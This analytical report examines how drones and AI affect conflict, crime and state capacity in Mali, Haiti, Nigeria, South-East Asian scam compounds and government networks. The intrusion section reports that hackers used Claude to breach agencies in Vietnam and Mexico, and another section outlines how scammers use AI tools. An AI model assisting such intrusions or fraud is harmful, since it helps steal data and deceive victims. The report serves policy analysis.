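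Most drones need little AI. Some used in Ukraine can recognise a target and attack it after losing contact with their operators, but a pilot steers the typical cheap attack drone through a camera. A count of drone strikes doesn't separate the two kinds, so the 115-fold rise mostly measures the spread of cheap aircraft. Armed groups also post videos of attacks filmed by their drones, which probably makes a drone strike more likely to enter a database than a night raid on a remote village.

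### Drones on both sides in Mali

Mali's military government is fighting JNIM, an al-Qaeda affiliate, and the Azawad Liberation Front, a Tuareg-led separatist group. About 2,500 men from Africa Corps, a Russian state paramilitary force, fight on the government's side. All four groups now use drones.

JNIM's first recorded drone attack, in September 2023, hurt nobody because neither of the bombs it dropped on a rival militia exploded. *African insurgents take war to the skies with off-the-shelf drones* (Corey-Boulet, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) reports ACLED data showing that the group had carried out 187 drone attacks by mid-November 2026. The separatists' attacks bring the total to 235 across four West African countries.

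The drones cost a few hundred dollars each, so price was probably not the main obstacle. The insurgents also needed people to teach them. The separatists' spokesman said Ukrainians had trained them on a 30-day course outside Mali in 2023, and they first used attack drones about ten months later. Ukraine denies supporting illegal armed groups in the region. United Nations experts reported that the Islamic State had sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to teach drone skills to its West African affiliates, much as its operatives taught ISWAP to use chatbots. The Institute for Security Studies' *Drones as weapons* finds that armed groups' use of drones seems to depend on outside support, the territory they hold and their members' technical knowledge.

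The government's side has used air power much more heavily. Reuters' *Russia's Africa Corps deploys new drone in Mali as strikes increase* (2026) gives weekly averages that Conflict Insights Group, an American research organisation, calculated from ACLED data:

| | 52 weeks before April 2026 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Air and drone strikes in Mali per week | just under 7 | nearly 16 |
| Deaths from them per week | just under 25 | more than 60 |
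| Deaths per strike | about 3.6 | about 3.8 |

These figures cover crewed aircraft as well as drones, and they don't separate the two sides. The government and its Russian partners probably carried out most of the strikes, since the insurgents have averaged little more than one drone attack a week across four countries since September 2023. At the recent rate, the number of air strikes in Mali over twelve weeks equals the number of JNIM drone attacks over three years.

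Despite this advantage in the air, the government's side suffered a serious defeat in April 2026, when the insurgents attacked across the country, seized several towns and killed the defence minister at his home near the capital. The government's side stepped up its strikes afterwards and has retaken some of the lost ground. Conflict Insights Group expects the civilian deaths to help the insurgents recruit. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies, an American defence research institute, links the armies of Mali and Burkina Faso and their Russian partners to more civilian deaths than to the region's two main jihadist groups combined, according to allAfrica's *Mounting Fatalities Linked to Militant Islamist Violence in Africa Amid Shifting Tactics* (2026).

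### Which side drones favour

Researchers disagree about whether states or armed groups have gained more from drones. Niccola Milnes, a security adviser quoted by Corey-Boulet and colleagues, says states have lost their monopoly of the sky. Allen (2026), in *Lessons from Africa’s Drone Wars*, also thinks accessible drones have given armed groups an advantage, and recommends that governments build several layers of defence.

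That monopoly was of little use to many African governments, however. Kurtz, Lacher and Tull point out in *The Myth of the Gamechanger* that few of them had air forces strong enough to give them an advantage over insurgents, and that outside powers carried out most air operations on the continent. Larger military drones gave these governments a new ability to attack from the air. The Modern War Institute's *Drones Aren’t the Solution to Africa’s Security Crises* concludes that the drones have not dramatically shifted the balance in the governments' favour, although governments keep buying more.

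Drones may have disappointed governments partly because an army has to protect every airfield, fuel depot and convoy, while an armed group can pick one to attack. Governments also have to hold towns, reopen courts and collect taxes, which still takes people on the ground even though drones can reach places where patrols can't go.

Armed groups haven't rebuilt their methods around drones either. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026) classes 76 per cent of JNIM's 2025 attacks as armed assaults. Garofalo (2026), in *From Insurgency to Regional Diffusion*, studied 170 of the group's attacks between 2019 and September 2026 and found that it had extended its reach without fundamentally changing its tactics.

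### The Haitian government's drones

Gangs hold most of Haiti's capital, and the government has attacked them with small drones carrying explosives. JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says* reports that Human Rights Watch counted 141 strikes, which killed at least 1,243 people between March 2025 and January 2026. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Civilians killed by Haiti gov’t drone strikes*, the dead included 17 children and at least 43 adults who apparently did not belong to criminal groups.

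Those 60 people are about 5 per cent of the dead, but the true share could be higher, because it is hard to establish afterwards who belonged to a gang. BINUH, the United Nations mission in Haiti, counted 69 ordinary residents among the people killed or injured by drones in a single quarter. In another quarter, it counted nine, six of them children.

In the quarter with 69 such victims, security force operations caused more than 69 per cent of the deaths and injuries that BINUH recorded. The state had therefore become able to do more physical harm than the gangs, at least for those three months. But a year after the strikes began, gangs still controlled 90 per cent of Port-au-Prince. By the UN's count, gangs killed nearly 6,000 people in 2025.

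It is also unclear how much of Haiti's new ability belongs to the state. Reuters' *Hundreds Killed in Haiti Drone Strikes Including 60 Civilians* (2026) reports that a private contractor, Vectus Global, supports the strikes. If the company supplies most of the skill, Haiti could lose the ability when the contract ends, as Mali could if Africa Corps left.

### ISWAP's attacks rose while the region's fell

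Vision of Humanity reports that ISWAP's attacks rose from 20 in 2024 to 92 in 2025, when they killed 384 people. ISWAP had been training commanders to use chatbots since 2023, but there are several reasons to doubt that this training is connected to the rise in attacks.

The training doesn't fit the timing of the rise well, because it was already under way in 2024, when the index recorded only 20 attacks. It could have taken a year or two to have an effect, but assuming a delay like that would let the training explain a rise at almost any date. Armed drones can't account for most of the rise either. ACLED has recorded only 15 ISWAP attacks with them since 2024. Even if all 15 happened in 2025, and the index counted each as a separate attack, they would make up about a fifth of the 72 extra attacks. This count may understate the drones' importance, though. *Drone Terror Rising* (Solano, 2026)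 reports that they played a key role when ISWAP attacked Nigerian forces in four places at once in October 2025.

The index attributes Nigeria's rising death toll to internal instability and the fighting between ISWAP and Boko Haram, as quoted in News Central TV's *Nigeria Ranks Fourth in Global Terrorism Index*.

Better attribution could also account for part of the increase. According to Channels TV's *Nigeria Ranks Among Most Terror-Affected Countries Globally* (2026), all terrorist attacks in Nigeria rose by 51, from 120 to 171. If ISWAP's attacks all took place in Nigeria, those by other groups or unknown attackers must have fallen from 100 to 79. Some of ISWAP's 72 extra attacks might be ones that analysts would have listed as "unknown" a year earlier. Better attribution can't explain the whole increase, since deaths from terrorism in Nigeria also rose by 46 per cent, to 750.

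But terrorism declined across the region. Worldwide, terrorism deaths fell by 28 per cent in 2025 and attacks by 22 per cent. ADF's *Terrorism Index Notes Fewer Attacks but Points to Entrenchment* (2026) reports, citing the index's lead author, that most of the fall was in sub-Saharan Africa. In Burkina Faso, deaths fell from 1,532 to 846. JNIM, the region's heaviest user of armed drones, carried out fewer attacks and killed fewer people than in 2024. ISWAP's rise doesn't show that chatbots helped it, because the same reasoning would imply that drones made JNIM less violent.

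Neither trend isolates the effect of AI, because the index doesn't record which groups or governments used it, or for which attacks. A fall in deaths also doesn't show that a state has recovered. In 2025 JNIM attacked fuel tankers on their way to Mali's capital, Bamako, to damage the economy and weaken the government. The index counts the people killed in such attacks, but its death toll doesn't reflect fuel shortages in the city.

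Even the direction of the trend depends on what researchers count:

| | Global Terrorism Index | Africa Center for Strategic Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Area | World | Africa |
| Period | 2025 | 12 months to mid-2026 |
| What it counts | Deaths from terrorist acts by non-state groups | Deaths linked to militant Islamist groups, including in air strikes |
| Deaths | 5,582 | 23,872 |
| Trend | Lowest since 2007 | Highest on record |

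ASIS International's *Terrorism Dropped in 2025* gives the index's totals, and allAfrica gives the Africa Center's. The Africa Center counts four times as many deaths in Africa as the index counts worldwide, mainly because it includes far more kinds of violence. For example, it attributes 5,980 of the deaths to remote violence, and air strikes caused more than 90 per cent of those. The periods also differ by six months, and JNIM's offensive in Mali took place in those months. The Africa Center thinks even its figures for the Sahel are too low, because the military governments there restrict reporting. These restrictions could therefore explain some of the recorded fall in Burkina Faso.

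### Scam centres in South-East Asia

Online fraud depends on language and false identities far more than armed attacks do, so generative AI should be more useful for fraud. The largest known operations are in Myanmar, Cambodia and Laos, where criminal groups run compounds whose workers deceive people online, often by posing as romantic partners or investment advisers.

Many of the workers are victims themselves. Traffickers lure them with false job adverts, and guards stop them from leaving. The UN human rights office reported in 2023 that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and about 100,000 in Cambodia might be in this position. INTERPOL said in 2025 that the trafficked workers came from 66 countries. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimated that people in East and South-East Asia lost between $18 billion and $37 billion to scams in 2023, and even the lower figure is more than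 the annual output of Laos.

AI can help at most stages of the fraud. Workers can use translation tools to approach people whose language they don't speak, image tools to create a false face for photographs and video calls, and chatbots to keep up a flattering conversation for weeks. INTERPOL has also reported criminals using AI to write the job adverts that bring workers to the compounds.

There is little evidence of how much difference AI makes to online fraud. UNODC found that mentions of deepfakes in the criminal online markets it monitored rose by more than 600 per cent in the first half of 2024. As with the drone figures, the increase may be from a small base, and some mentions may be advertisements that nobody answered. The estimates of losses don't separate frauds that used AI from those that didn't. The fraud industry already had a vast workforce in 2023, when chatbots were new,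 so it must have grown mainly through forced labour, ordinary phones and lax or corrupt policing.

AI could shrink that workforce or let it reach more people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a compound has 1,000 workers who each keep up 10 conversations, and that AI lets each manage 50. The owners could reach 50,000 people instead of 10,000, or the same 10,000 with 200 workers. A newer Brookings analysis predicts that crime will need far fewer people, and that criminal groups, which have won political support by employing people who can't find legal work, may rely more on coercion if they stop hiring.

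### Criminal income without territory

Armed groups have traditionally relied on land for income because it gave them people to tax, crops to sell and roads to control. Brookings argues that online fraud, ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) and digital currencies are making them less reliant on land. Its estimate of global profits from such crimes is very wide, from hundreds of billions of dollars to more than a trillion a year, and most of its analysis is a forecast for the next two decades.

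The scam centres only partly fit the forecast. Their victims may live on another continent, but the compounds need buildings, guards, electricity and officials who leave them alone. In May 2025 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the Karen National Army, a militia in Myanmar near the Thai border, which it accused of leasing land and selling electricity to scam operators. Online fraud seems to have made the militia's land more valuable. In Laos, the best-known centres are in a special economic zone run by a casino company.

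The compounds' need for electricity and internet access also makes them vulnerable. In February 2025 Thailand cut off electricity to several border areas of Myanmar where scam centres operated, and in October SpaceX said it had disabled more than 2,500 Starlink terminals near suspected centres. Thailand and SpaceX were able to put pressure on the compounds when Myanmar's own government could not or would not.

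If AI shrank a fraud operation's workforce to a few people in a rented flat, large compounds would lose much of their purpose. Brookings still expects some territory to matter, particularly havens where a government protects criminals from foreign police. A low-capacity state might provide such a haven unintentionally, because its police can't reach the area or because criminals pay the police more than the state does.

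That kind of corruption directly hollows out the state. A hypothetical district police chief earns $300 a month from the state and $3,000 from a scam compound. His station stays open and he still wears the uniform, but the compound has bought his loyalty. Catching him is difficult because the victims who might complain are abroad. In October 2025 American prosecutors alleged similar corruption in Cambodia, charging the chairman of Prince Group, a large conglomerate, with running forced-labour scam compounds and using bribes to protect them. The company denied wrongdoing.

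Online income might also change how armed groups treat the people around them. A group that lives on local taxes has some reason to keep roads open and markets safe, because traders with no business can't pay. It would have less reason to do so if it lived on fraud against foreigners. It would still collect some taxes, since Brookings notes that groups also tax people to make them obey. Brookings also expects criminals to put more effort into bribing, threatening or deceiving the people who look after data. In a low-capacity state, their target could be the only clerk with the password to the land register.

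### Intrusions into government systems

AI companies and security researchers have documented a few cases of hackers using AI against governments outside the rich world. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese hacking operation had used Claude for nine months against targets in Vietnam and appeared to have breached telecoms companies, government databases and systems for managing agriculture. In February 2026 Bloomberg reported a security company's finding that a hacker had used Claude to break into several Mexican government agencies and steal about 150 gigabytes of data. Some of the agencies said they had found no breach.

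Vietnam and Mexico have much larger administrations than Chad or Haiti, so these cases are only indirect evidence about the weakest states. They show that AI can assist with several steps of a real intrusion, but not whether the same hackers would have failed without it. Skilled groups were stealing government data long before chatbots existed, and AI probably makes more difference to someone who would otherwise have needed a team.

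Published cases are also a poor guide to how common such attacks are. They come from hosted models, so they leave out hackers who used open-weight ones. Many victims may not notice an attack, and a country may have no reported intrusions because nobody is looking for them. In a survey that INTERPOL published in 2025, only 30 per cent of the African countries that replied had a system for reporting cyber incidents, and 19 per cent had a database of threats.

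Very weak states have some accidental protection from hackers, because a ministry that keeps its files on paper has little for them to steal. They lose this protection as they digitize their records. A digital staff register could help an education ministry find ghost workers on its payroll, but it could also let a hacker abroad copy every teacher's address in a few minutes. The ministry would need someone to install updates, restrict access to the records and keep a backup.

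### Fraud detection by banks and police

Banks were using predictive AI against fraud well before criminals had chatbots. Even when a criminal's message is convincing, the money still has to move through accounts, where it leaves a pattern that banks can look for. The innovation arm of India's central bank has developed MuleHunter.AI, which searches for the "mule" accounts that criminals use to pass on stolen money. A bank can use such a system without knowing whether a person or a chatbot wrote the messages.

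Fraud-detection systems also need staff to check their alerts. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day, of which 100 are fraudulent, and its model catches 90 per cent of the frauds but wrongly flags one honest payment in a thousand. It would raise about 1,090 alerts a day, of which about 1,000 would be false. If each alert took ten minutes to check, the bank would need 23 people working eight-hour days. With too few staff, it would have to ignore alerts or freeze the accounts of many honest customers.

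Banks and mobile money companies can often afford those people when a police force can't, so a weak state may get useful protection from private firms. The firms can stop a payment, but they can't arrest anyone. Police forces need investigators and help from other countries to make arrests, since the criminal, the victim and the money may be in three different places. In an operation that INTERPOL coordinated between June and August 2025, police from 18 African countries and Britain arrested 1,209 people and recovered $97.4 million. INTERPOL and private companies had given the investigators training and intelligence beforehand.
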